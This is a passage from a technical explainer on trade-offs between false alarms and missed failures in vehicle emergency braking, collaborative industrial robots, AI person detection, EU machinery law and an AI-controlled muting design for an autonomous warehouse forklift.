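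The totals also compare the whole rule with having no rule, so they don't isolate the benefit of moving from the carmakers' mixed standard to a complete ban on contact, which was the choice in dispute.

### Prevented crashes and reported false alarms

IIHS estimates, which NHTSA cites, suggest that AEB halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front and cuts crashes with pedestrians by 25% to 27%. These estimates are for systems built before FMVSS 127 set stricter requirements. Neither figure includes crashes in which a car brakes unnecessarily and is hit from behind, so those need a separate count.

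Evidence on needless braking comes mainly from complaints and defect investigations. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after a software update that could cause false collision warnings or unexpected emergency braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened two larger investigations.

| Investigation opened in February 2022 | Vehicles | Complaints | Vehicles per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord and CR-V | About 1.7 million | 278 | About 6,100 |
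| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | About 416,000 | 354 | About 1,200 |

Six of the Honda complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. When the agency opened its Tesla investigation, it knew of no crashes or injuries in those cases. In 2024 it widened the Honda investigation to nearly 3 million vehicles.

Tesla's complaint rate was about five times Honda's, but its cars did not necessarily brake needlessly five times as often. The Tesla complaints concerned cars using driver assistance, which can slow a car without any emergency. They also came in over only nine months, and news coverage may have encouraged more owners to report. Most drivers who experience a false alarm never tell the government, and some drivers may report a false alarm when the car had detected something they had not seen.

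Complaint counts also lack the figures needed to calculate a false-alarm rate, such as miles driven and the number of times the system braked correctly. They are even less useful for measuring missed failures, because a driver who hits the car in front is likely to blame themselves or the other driver and may never wonder why AEB did not brake. Complaints can alert a regulator to a fault in a particular model, but they cannot show whether a threshold is too sensitive or too strict.

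### The dispute over the deadline

The rule originally gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. IIHS called this too generous in 2024, and the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024) quoted it as saying that manufacturers could feasibly comply "far sooner". Carmakers petitioned for changes, and in November 2024 NHTSA made minor corrections and rejected their other requests.

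*The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes what happened after the November decision. The Alliance's president called it "disastrous" and predicted that it would endlessly frustrate drivers. In January 2025 the group asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The new administration then began its own review, and the court case has been on hold since February 2025.

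On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of model year 2025 vehicles found that they still had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speeds and in poor light. The agency's head said the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". That weakens the 2024 argument that rapid improvement would soon make the standard easy to meet. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the extension, which is only a proposal despite the announcement's title. The agency has also asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking, which it would need to estimate the cost of false alarms.

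*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calling the delay unnecessary and dangerous. On the agency's 2024 estimates, two years of new vehicles built below the standard could lead to up to 724 more deaths and about 48,600 more injuries. The actual numbers would be smaller because some manufacturers will comply early. If others could meet the 2029 deadline only by making their systems oversensitive, the delay would also prevent some needless braking, but nobody has published a comparable estimate of how much.

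### Adding up costs or requiring safety

The agency's estimate is a cost–benefit analysis. It converts deaths, injuries and expenses into money, adds them up and favours a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. The expected-cost rule for stopping a robot works the same way.

British workplace safety law puts more weight on safety. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Courts interpret that phrase using *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported tunnel collapsed. An employer may omit a precaution only if its cost, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, and the employer must prove this.

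The law does not define "grossly" with a number. At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, Britain's safety regulator suggested that the cost of reducing a risk to workers could reach three times the benefit before it became grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, it suggested a factor of two for low risks and ten for high ones. Suppose a better sensor costs $300,000 and would prevent harm worth $150,000. It fails an ordinary cost–benefit test, but an employer who has to spend up to three times the benefit must buy it, because it costs only twice the benefit.

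FMVSS 127 as a whole would pass either test, because its estimated benefits are 17 to 21 times its costs. The two approaches differ over closer decisions, such as where to set a threshold. With a disproportion factor k, the stopping rule from the first section becomes

p > C_false / (C_false + k × C_miss).

In the kitchen example, 0.94% of alarms were real. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the ordinary threshold is about 2%, so the robot should ignore the alarms. With k = 3, the threshold falls to about 0.7%, so the robot should stop.

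This works neatly only if a false alarm costs nothing but time and money. Needless braking can injure people too, and there is no reason to give extra weight to injuries from missed failures but not to injuries from false alarms. If C_false consists of an ordinary cost M and an expected injury cost J, the factor should apply to J as well:

p > (M + k × J) / (M + k × J + k × C_miss).

Suppose a miss costs 1,000 units and a false alarm costs 1 unit, half of it from the risk of injury. The threshold is then 0.1% with k = 1 and about 0.055% with k = 10. It cannot fall below about 0.05%, the point at which the two risks of injury balance, however large k becomes. So when false alarms are themselves dangerous, even a strong preference for safety over money cannot justify an unlimited number of them.

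NHTSA used elements of both approaches. It calculated costs and benefits, but also relied on a 1983 Supreme Court decision that Congress meant safety to be the "preeminent factor" in vehicle standards. When it rejected the Alliance's proposal for low-speed impacts with pedestrians, it said that hitting a person with a vehicle was unacceptable at any speed. It did not weigh the extra injuries against the false alarms that the proposal might have prevented.

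### Who bears each error

Both approaches can hide the fact that the two errors fall on different people.

| Person | Harm from a missed failure | Harm from needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Driver and passengers | Injury, damage to their car | A jolt, a risk of being hit from behind |
| People in the car ahead | Injury, damage to their car | Almost none |
| Pedestrian in the road | Severe injury or death | Almost none |
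| Driver or motorcyclist behind | A possible pile-up | A risk of hitting the braking car |

A pedestrian is safest if the car brakes at the slightest sign of a possible collision, while a motorcyclist close behind would want it to brake only on stronger evidence. Neither chose the car or gains anything from the trip. The owner gains from the trip, pays for the system, feels every false alarm and can complain to the manufacturer.

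Manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to avoid false alarms and a weaker one to protect pedestrians. NHTSA noted that carmakers had usually reduced false alarms even without specific requirements. It doubted that the market would spread pedestrian braking as quickly as braking for other cars, because the people it protects are outside the vehicle. Annual pedestrian deaths rose from 4,302 in 2010 to an estimated 7,345 in 2022. That is a good reason for a regulator to focus mostly on missed failures, as FMVSS 127 does, but people in the cars behind still depend on two short tests and the agency's defect investigations to protect them from false braking.

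The standard also leaves out some people at risk, because its tests use only cars and pedestrians. IIHS told Carrier Management that systems that also recognised motorcycles, bicycles and heavy trucks could save another 1,000 lives a year.

A company that uses robots near the public has similar incentives. It gains from the robot's work and pays for every needless stop, while a visitor may bear most of the harm from a missed failure. Suppose a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, but the company expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm. Stopping the robot then makes financial sense for the company only when the chance of a real failure is above about 1%, instead of 0.1%. If 0.94% of the alarms are real, as in the kitchen example, the company saves money by ignoring them all, although acting on them would prevent far more harm than it caused.

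## Industrial robots beside workers: limits on speed, distance and force

FMVSS 127 tests a detector in staged crash scenarios. Factory safety relies less on a detector being right. An industrial robot works in a known place at a known speed, so engineers can calculate how far it must stay from people, or how gently it must move, for a fault to do little harm.

A robot arm that fetches parts and hands them to a worker at an assembly bench, with no cage between them, is governed by ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition includes the requirements for shared workspaces that used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, according to ANSI, the US standards institute. It also requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few, as a robot maker explains in Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A safety function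 is a protective function, such as a speed limit or an emergency stop, whose rate of dangerous failure has been assessed against a standard.

The new edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications instead. IDEC, an automation supplier, says this is because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade. Brandt agrees that only a finished application can be called safe, not a robot on its own.

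Designers of such applications mostly use one or both of two safeguards. Speed-and-separation monitoring keeps the moving arm away from the worker. Power-and-force limiting lets the arm touch the worker, but only gently.

### Keeping a distance

In speed-and-separation monitoring, sensors track how close the worker is, and the arm slows or stops before the two can meet. The smallest acceptable distance is

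S = v_p × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + b + m.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_p | Speed of the person towards the robot | 1.6 m/s |
| v_r | Speed of the robot towards the person | 1 m/s |
| t_r | Reaction time, from the person's arrival to the start of braking | 0.1 s |
| t_s | Time the robot takes to stop once it brakes | 0.3 s |
| b | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
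| m | Margins for measurement error and for a hand that reaches past the sensor | 0.3 m |

The person keeps walking for the whole 0.4 seconds and covers 0.64 metres. The robot moves 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and 0.15 metres afterwards. With the margins, the total is

0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.19 metres.

More than half of this distance comes from the person's movement, so it depends heavily on the speed the designer assumes. A hand moving at 2 m/s raises the total to 1.35 metres, and someone running at 3 m/s raises it to 1.75 metres. A person who moves faster than the assumed speed can reach the arm before it stops, even if every sensor works perfectly.

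The formula also puts a price on avoiding false alarms. If the software spends an extra 0.1 seconds confirming that it has really seen a person, both parties keep moving towards each other in the meantime. The distance grows by

(1.6 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.26 metres.

A one-second delay, like the one in Uber's software before braking, would add 2.6 metres and bring the total to almost 3.8 metres. Uber could add its delay without giving anything up in advance, but a factory that follows the formula has to set aside the extra floor space before the robot starts work.

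The extra space can also cause needless stops. Suppose the arm can reach 0.5 metres from its base, so the protected zone is a circle with a radius of 1.69 metres. Taking another 0.1 seconds to confirm a detection widens the radius to 1.95 metres and increases the area by a third. The robot will then stop less often for reflections and dust but more often for people walking past. Whether it makes fewer stops in total depends on how busy the surrounding floor is.

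Slowing the arm is often a better remedy. If it brakes equally hard at every speed, the required distance falls quickly as it slows.

| Robot speed | Required distance |
|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.19 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m |

A robot can halve its speed when someone comes within 1.2 metres and stop only when they come much closer. A false detection at the outer boundary then slows the robot for a few seconds instead of forcing it to stop and restart.

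*Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (Marvel, 2013) proposes scoring such a system's overall performance on both safety and productivity. The score measures how deeply imaginary protective bubbles around the robot and the obstacle overlap when separation fails. A deeper overlap is a worse failure. Overlaps happen more often than collisions, so they give designers more data.

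### False and missed detections in a virtual workcell

The separation formula assumes that the sensors detect the person. In *False positives and negatives in human-robot collision prevention*, Piamba, Rengifo and Guzmán (2025) studied how the choice and placement of sensors affect both false alarms and missed detections. They built a virtual-reality copy of the UR3, a small arm from Universal Robots, and fitted it with simulated proximity sensors that each scanned a narrow cone. The arm stopped when a sensor detected something within range.

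The researchers compared three layouts. The all-round layout has rings of sensors at three of the arm's main joints, the end-joint layout covers the three joints nearest the gripper, and the lateral layout has a few sensors on the sides of the arm and at its tip. They tested each layout with every combination of three detection ranges, two cone angles, two sampling rates and two noise levels. They ran each of the resulting 72 setups three times, for 216 automated runs. In every run, one object appeared in the arm's path while it was picking up a part, another while it was placing the part and a third on its way back.

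A false positive was a detection of something that was not an obstacle, and a false negative was a collision with an object that the sensors had missed. The table shows how the average count per run changed with each setting.

| Change | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Range from 15 to 30 cm | +77 | −1.1 |
| Range from 30 to 50 cm | No clear change | No clear change |
| Cone angle from 4° to 25° | +82 | −1.1 |
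| All-round to end-joint layout | −53 | −6.1 |
| All-round to lateral layout | −248 | No clear change |

Range and angle behave like a threshold, in that increasing either one adds about 72 false positives for each collision avoided. Moving the sensors from the all-round to the end-joint positions reduced both false positives and collisions, so better placement, like better evidence, can raise a detector's whole ROC curve. Sampling rate and noise had no clear effect on either error.

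The researchers then ran 24 trials with a person in a headset, who assembled a toy vehicle from parts the robot delivered and carried other objects across the robot's workspace. The sensors were invisible, so the person could not deliberately avoid them. In the next table, setting A has a range of 30 cm and an angle of 25°, and the less sensitive setting B has a range of 15 cm and an angle of 4°.

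| Layout | False positives, A | False negatives, A | False positives, B | False negatives, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-round | 344 | 4.5 | 196 | 6.25 |
| End-joint | 329 | 3.75 | 168 | 7.75 |
| Lateral | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 9.75 |

The lateral layout has no false positives, but it misses more of the person. Piamba and colleagues explain that its few sensors do not detect the robot's own body, which triggers the sensors in the other layouts. They prefer the end-joint layout because a collision is worse than a stop. They also recommend the wide 25° cone, saying that it reduces false positives, but their own results show that it increases them. A better reason to use it is that it reduces collisions.

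Even the best combination averaged almost four undetected collisions per run. Because the task deliberately sent the person through the robot's path, that figure doesn't show how often collisions happen in a real factory. The false positives can't be converted directly into lost time either. When a run had hundreds, the software probably counted many separate detections during a single stop. But the results are a good reason to ask what happens to a worker the sensors fail to detect.

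### Limiting the force of a collision

Power-and-force limiting makes collisions tolerable. Besides using the weak motors and padding described in the first section, designers can have the controller measure the load on each joint and stop the arm when it meets unexpected resistance. The controller detects the collision directly, so it does not have to recognise a person.

The main costs are speed and payload. As a simple model, treat the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring. The spring absorbs the energy of the impact, and the peak force is highest when it is fully compressed. The fastest speed that keeps the peak force below F is

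v = F / √(μ × k),

where k is the stiffness of the body part. The term μ combines the moving mass of the robot, m_r, with the mass of the body part, m_p:

μ = m_r × m_p / (m_r + m_p).

For a brief bump on the chest, illustrative values are 280 newtons for F, 25 newtons per millimetre for k and 40 kg for m_p. With these values fixed, the permitted speed depends on the moving mass of the robot and whatever it carries.

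| Moving mass of arm and load | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 5 kg | 0.84 m/s |
| 10 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| 20 kg | 0.48 m/s |
| 50 kg | 0.38 m/s |

With 20 kg in motion, the arm needs more than two seconds to travel a metre, twice as long as the arm in the separation example. It has to move that slowly all day, even when nobody is nearby. Many designers therefore combine the two safeguards, so that the arm moves fast when the area is empty and slowly when someone is close. Safety then depends partly on detection again, because an arm that fails to detect an approaching worker will still be moving at full speed.

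Force limits protect people only from the kind of contact the designer planned for. A force of 50 newtons spread over a square centimetre is a firm push, but on a screwdriver tip of one square millimetre the pressure is 100 times as high. A skull compresses much less than a chest, so an impact at the same speed produces a higher force. Under ISO/TS 15066, designers should prevent contact with the head and face wherever they reasonably can. If the arm pins a hand against the bench, the force continues after the impact, so the arm has to release the hand as well as stop.

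A heavy load can also injure someone if the robot drops it. A 10 kg box that falls one metre has about 98 joules of energy, while the limit for a contact with the chest is about 1.6 joules. Limiting the arm's force doesn't protect a worker whose foot is under the box, so either the gripper has to keep its hold when the power fails or the worker has to stay out from under the load.

Where force limiting works, a collision causes at most a bruise, so the operator can set a failure detector's threshold mainly to save time.

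### Performance levels

Designers who rely on a sensor and a stop command to protect someone need to know how often that combination fails. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. Most protective functions on industrial robots need level d, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (114 years) of continuous operation.

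Brandt points out that the limit applies to the whole safety function. If a scanner fails dangerously 0.3 times per million hours, its controller 0.1 times and the robot's braking system 0.4 times, the total is 0.8 and the function meets level d. Adding another essential component that fails dangerously 0.5 times per million hours would raise the total to 1.3, which is over the limit.

The previous edition of ISO 10218 also required an architecture in which a single fault cannot disable the safety function, usually by duplicating components. In *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, Markus Winter explains that the new edition drops this requirement if the failure rate is low enough. This change helps makers of components with well-documented failure rates, but it does little for learned detectors because their developers struggle to establish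 those rates.

A learned detector's miss rate also differs from the failure rate in a performance level. The performance level is based on the hourly rate of faults that leave a safety function unable to act, such as a relay's contacts welding together. A detector may miss a crouching worker even without a fault, and its developers measure such misses as a share of the people or events in a test.

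Converting the share of entries a detector misses into misses per hour requires knowing how often workers enter the danger zone. If a worker enters ten times an hour and the detector misses 1% of entries, it misses one every ten hours, which is 100,000 times the level d limit. To stay within the limit, it could miss no more than one entry in ten million.

The same arithmetic applies to failure detectors. At the threshold used for its main results, FIPER missed 9% of failures. A detector with that miss rate would let through fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours only if such failures began less than once in about 90,000 hours, or roughly ten years of continuous work.

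### Proving that failures are rare

The 3/n rule shows how long it would take to demonstrate level d by testing alone. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one dangerous failure per million hours, a developer needs

3 / (1/1,000,000) = 3 million hours

without a single dangerous failure. One robot would take about 342 years. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night would take 125 days, which sounds feasible for a large manufacturer, but three conditions make it harder.

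The developers have to notice every dangerous failure, including those that hurt nobody. If one occurs, the required operating time rises to about 4.7 million hours. The hours also have to resemble future use, so hours in bright, tidy factories provide little evidence of safety in a dim one. The software has to stay the same too, because retraining the network may introduce mistakes that the earlier hours could not have revealed.

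Makers of conventional safety devices rarely attempt such a test. They calculate the failure rate from records of how often each part wears out, add a second channel in case the first fails, and build in regular self-checks. The calculation works because two relays seldom break in the same hour, but two copies of a neural network can miss the same crouching worker at the same moment. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats several protective layers at once.

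Designers can avoid the problem by not relying on the learned software for safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. In the second arrangement, a VLA can control the arm and a learned failure detector can watch it, while a conventional scanner and speed limit protect the worker. The safety calculation assumes that the failure detector misses every failure.

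A detector can still be useful even if the risk calculation gives it no credit as a safeguard. It might slow the arm before a worker reaches the scanner's boundary, or stop a failing job before it damages parts. Its misses add nothing to the calculated risk, and its false alarms mostly waste time. The operator can then set its threshold as in the RESCUE experiment, by comparing time saved with time lost. This holds only while the scanner and the speed limit stay on.

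### The case for certifying AI person detection

Keeping AI out of the safety function leads to needless stops. A light barrier or laser scanner stops the arm for anything that enters its field, including a driverless cart delivering parts. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, a paper by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues for a detector that can tell people from carts, so that the arm would stop only for people. Fewer needless stops would also give workers less reason to bypass the protection.

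The researchers do not claim that such a detector is ready, but they propose developing one through a cycle adapted from a standard for cars. Developers define what the detector must achieve and list the conditions it will face, such as lighting, walking speeds and objects that people carry. They then collect images that cover those conditions, test the detector, look for patterns in its mistakes and start again.

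Their own prototype has three ceiling cameras above a robot arm. They tested its AI on 2,520 images, and it missed 1,897 of the 7,532 markings of people, or 25%. The images were deliberately difficult, with people partly hidden or completely covered by protective clothing. The figure counts each camera view separately, so one camera may have seen a person whom another missed.

Kurzidem and colleagues set a target of level b, which allows up to one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, ten times the limit for level d. They suggest reaching it by combining several images. If each image has a 25.18% chance of missing a person, and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in nine images in a row is

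0.2518⁹ ≈ 0.000004,

which is below the target figure of 0.00001.

This mistakenly compares a chance per nine images with a limit per hour. If a worker enters the area ten times an hour and the detector has nine images of each entry, it would miss about 0.00004 entries per hour, four times the limit. If misses are independent between images, eleven images would be enough for level b and twelve for level d, so correcting the mistake takes only two or three more images per entry.

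The independence assumption is much harder to defend, and the researchers say that the calculation depends on it. Their examples of missed people include someone bending down to tie a shoe and someone mostly hidden behind a box. Such a person looks much the same from one image to the next. If 1% of entries involve a posture or clothing that the network never recognises, no number of images will reduce the miss rate below 1%. At ten entries an hour, that is 10,000 times the level b limit.

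Combining images also has drawbacks that the miss rate does not reflect. Capturing nine images at 30 images per second takes 0.3 seconds, which would add up to 0.78 metres to the separation distance in the earlier example. To achieve the calculated miss rate, the arm must stop if the network detects a person in any of the nine images. If the network mistakes an object for a person in one image in 10,000, it will stop the arm about 11 times an hour. The researchers focused on misses and give no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot tell whether their detector would interrupt work less than a scanner does.

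The prototype's second layer is a conventional program that detects movement. It can detect a person whom the network fails to recognise, and because it works on a different principle, it is less likely to fail at the same time than a second network would. Both layers may still miss someone who crouches without moving. Carts also move, so if the arm stops for all movement, the factory loses the benefit it wanted from AI. If the arm ignores movement that the network has identified as a cart, neither layer protects a worker whom the network mistakes for one.

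No standard yet sets out how a factory can certify such a system. The 2024 technical report describes methods and risks, and the same two bodies are working on a more detailed successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its second part will give guidance on AI within safety functions and on conventional functions that protect people from AI. The third part, with examples of application, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Such guidance could give developers and assessors an agreed way to argue that a detector is good enough, but it cannot make the misses independent or reduce the three million hours.

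### European rules from January 2027

European law will apply to these systems before the technical guidance is complete. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It treats software as a safety component if the software performs a safety function and is sold separately. Manufacturers must reduce risks in much the same order as the protective layers in the first section, with warnings and training last.

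The strictest procedures apply to safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess these components, as well as such systems built into a machine. Conventional devices for detecting people are in a less strict category, and manufacturers can assess these themselves if they follow the relevant harmonised standards.

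The European Union text adds several requirements for the control systems of self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy:

- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- It must record data on the safety-related decisions of its software, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the ways in which the machine's behaviour is meant to change after sale.

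The control system of any machine must prevent changes to its settings that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. Protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command. That rule suits an arm bolted to the floor, but stopping may be unsafe for a robot that has to balance, and standards for such robots must account for this.

It is unclear which detectors count as self-evolving, because the Regulation never defines the term (Cristal Standards, 2025). If it covers only software that keeps learning after sale, SAFE and most of the other detectors described earlier would fall outside it, since they learn once and then stay fixed. On a broader reading, any safety component whose behaviour comes from machine learning needs an independent assessment.

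A second law, the AI Act, would have imposed its own requirements on AI safety components in machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026. The AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The rules will also apply in Northern Ireland, and a UK government memorandum to the Northern Ireland Assembly lists what they must cover, including data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and risk management.

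For about 18 months, the Machinery Regulation will apply without the detailed AI requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. How much protection the change preserves will depend on what the Commission writes.

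The Omnibus also redefined "safety component" under the AI Act to exclude AI that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience, and to include AI whose failure would endanger someone's health or safety. A failure detector that only saves time, while a certified scanner protects the worker, would probably fall outside the definition. The same software could fall within it if the factory removed the scanner and relied on the detector instead.

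Trade unionists fear that the definition will be narrowed further. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, warn that this could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. They imagine a vehicle whose AI fails to recognise a colleague, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The Machinery Regulation's recording requirement only partly addresses this. It covers self-evolving systems, a category whose scope is still unclear, and the data is recorded solely to show national authorities that the machine complies. The requirement gives an injured worker no right to see the record.

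## An autonomous forklift whose onboard protection is muted to avoid false stops

In the factory examples, an operator could tune a learned detector to save time because a conventional scanner and a speed limit still protected the worker. But in a warehouse design that the chip company NVIDIA published in June 2026, AI software connected to cameras decides when to switch off a forklift's onboard protection. Quartz (2026) reports that NVIDIA released the design as an open-source project in early access.

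The driverless forklift loads pallets into trailers at a loading dock. Its onboard sensors slow or stop it when something comes too close. That works on an open floor, but in a trailer the walls and cargo are always close. NVIDIA explains that the sensors mistake them for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. Changing the threshold would not help, because a sensor set to ignore a wall 20 centimetres away would also ignore a leg at that distance.

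### Muting with and without AI

Muting is the deliberate, temporary suspension of a safety function under set conditions. Factories often use it where a conveyor carries pallets through a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops a machine when something interrupts it. Without muting, every pallet would stop the machine. ABB's *SF_MutingPar* documents a muting program that uses four extra sensors. If the sensors respond in the wrong order or the pallet takes too long, the program locks the machine or requires a restart. A signal shows when muting is active, and the designer must place the sensors so that nobody can enter unprotected.

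NVIDIA's design replaces those sensors with cameras and a neural network. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* gives the rule, which mutes the onboard protection when three conditions hold:

- The forklift is in the trailer.
- The count of people in the trailer is zero.
- Nobody is in a restricted area around the trailer's entrance.

If any of these stops being true, the software sends a command to restore the protection.

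### One person steps into the loading area

Suppose the forklift is working in the trailer with its protection muted, and a worker steps into the restricted area to pick up a dropped scanner.

| Component | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Finds and tracks people and forklifts in the camera images | A report that a person is in the restricted area |
| Trust monitor | Compares each camera's images with a record of how they normally look | Whether each camera is trustworthy |
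| Event integrator | Combines reports from several cameras and discards late ones | A combined report, with the camera's trust status |
| Decision maker | Applies the muting rule | A command to restore the forklift's protection |

If everything works, the onboard sensors are active again before the worker gets near the forklift.

The decision maker can run on a separate processor with its own power supply and clock, so a crash in the main AI software cannot corrupt its rule. But it still relies on perception and the event integrator, which run elsewhere, for all its information about the loading area. If perception fails to detect a person there, the decision maker will follow its rule and mute the protection.

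Each step also takes time. The integrator matches reports that arrive within a set time window, and NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* suggests a window of 250 to 300 milliseconds if reports from different cameras are not combined. If the command waited the full 300 milliseconds, a forklift moving at 2 metres per second would travel another 60 centimetres. The restricted area has to be large enough to allow for this delay, as does the separation distance around a factory robot.

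### When the cameras miss the person

If perception misses the worker, the restricted area appears empty and the forklift keeps moving with its protection muted. On an ordinary forklift, the onboard sensors might still have detected the worker.

Mistakes about people inside the trailer can last longer. The software counts them by detecting when someone crosses a virtual line at the entrance, so a person who enters undetected stays uncounted. If two people are inside and the software counts one person's exit twice, the total falls to zero while the other is still there. If it misses the last person's exit, the total stays at one after the trailer is empty, and the forklift goes back to crawling.

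The integrator's settings create a trade-off between false alarms and missed failures. According to NVIDIA, a report must reach a high confidence threshold before the integrator forwards it. Raising that threshold prevents a shadow from needlessly restoring the protection, but it could also suppress a report of a worker who is clearly visible to only one camera. The integrator also discards late reports so that decisions use recent information. If a discarded report showed someone entering the trailer, the count would stay wrong.

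A false detection of a person only restores the onboard protection, which slows the forklift for a while. A missed person could be crushed against the trailer wall, so the expected-cost rule from the first section favours a sensitive setting. The saving also depends on keeping to the conditions NVIDIA tested. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* states that the design controls a single forklift, and that when two are in the area the software may not reliably match a command to the right one.

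### A monitor for the cameras

The trust monitor detects failures in the camera images that another detector uses. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* describes how the monitor records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and colour, then looks for changes caused by problems such as a blocked lens, condensation or a lost video stream. At start-up, it reports every camera as untrustworthy until enough good images have arrived. It does the same for any camera whose images it cannot analyse because of a fault in the monitor itself.

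Even in a sharp, well-lit image, the object detector may miss a worker crouching behind a pallet, and the trust monitor will raise no alarm. Lerch (2026) distinguishes such detector failures from unfamiliar images and proposes a monitor that compares the detector's internal features with those of a separate vision model. The monitor treats a mismatch as a sign that the detector may have missed someone.

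Suppose perception misses 1% of the people who enter, and poor images cause 30% of those misses. If the trust monitor catches 90% of the poor images, the share of people who remain undetected is

0.7% + 0.3% × 0.1 = 0.73%.

The true combined miss rate is about seven times the 0.1% that a designer would get by multiplying the 1% miss rate by the monitor's 10% miss rate, because the monitor can only prevent the kind of miss it checks for.

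The software can also overlook a poor image. To avoid switching back and forth, it reports only sustained changes, so a brief cloud of steam could hide a worker without triggering an alarm. NVIDIA also supplies default references for a three-camera example. If a warehouse keeps that example's camera names and makes no local recording, the software uses the defaults and compares the warehouse's images with another site's normal conditions.

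The system's response to an alarm from the trust monitor is less clear. NVIDIA says in its announcement that the decision maker restores the onboard protection until conditions recover, but the published muting rule has no condition for a single untrustworthy camera. In its integration instructions, NVIDIA tells developers to discard reports from that camera. The decision maker enters its safe state only when every camera relevant to safety is untrustworthy.

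A false alarm about a camera can make the system miss a person. Suppose three cameras cover the area, only one of them can see a worker, and the trust monitor wrongly rejects that camera. The decision maker then discards a correct detection and leaves the protection muted. A genuine alarm about a dirty lens could have the same effect if the camera still detected the worker. A developer could prevent this by restoring the protection whenever the monitor rejects any necessary camera, but the forklift would then run slowly more often.

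The opposite problem arises when the software merges images from several cameras into one three-dimensional view. Reports from that view don't record which camera they came from, so NVIDIA warns that the software still treats them as reliable after judging one camera unreliable. Poor images can keep influencing the decision until every relevant camera has failed.

### Lost messages and restarts

The muting rule treats the absence of a report as evidence that the area is empty. A light curtain, by contrast, stops the machine if its lamp fails, just as it does when a person breaks the beam. In NVIDIA's software, some communication errors and unreadable messages produce no alarm and appear only as an "absence of events". The decision maker's time limit for stale information may catch some of these faults.

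The components also send each other regular signals, called heartbeats, to show that they are still running. With the default settings, the program that receives commands for the forklift declares a fault after ten missed heartbeats, or

5 + 9 × 5.5 = 54.5 seconds.

The example commands in the guide raise the limit to 100 missed heartbeats, or about nine minutes. NVIDIA says this is only for demonstrations over an unreliable connection. In either case, a forklift could stay muted after losing contact unless its own controller has a shorter limit. This delay also avoids false alarms, but a worker can walk into the trailer in a few seconds.

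When the decision maker detects a serious fault, it restores the protection and keeps it on until a release request arrives. It then checks that the fault has cleared, but NVIDIA warns that it "cannot see the work area", so a person has to confirm that the trailer and restricted area are empty. The release also resets the decision maker's internal state, including its count of people, so anyone still inside would probably go uncounted. Restarting the command receiver sends a release request automatically, and if the fault has cleared, the release goes ahead without anyone checking the area.

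### Layers that fail together

The forklift appears to have two protective layers against hitting a person, the external cameras and the onboard sensors. Suppose each misses 1% of people. If their misses are independent, both miss

0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses share a cause, such as a worker lying flat on the floor. That cause defeats both layers for 0.1% of people. The remaining 0.9% of misses coincide only by chance, so the total is

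0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.00108,

or about 1 in 900. This is what makes a common-cause failure so damaging.

| Share of each layer's misses with a common cause | Both layers miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
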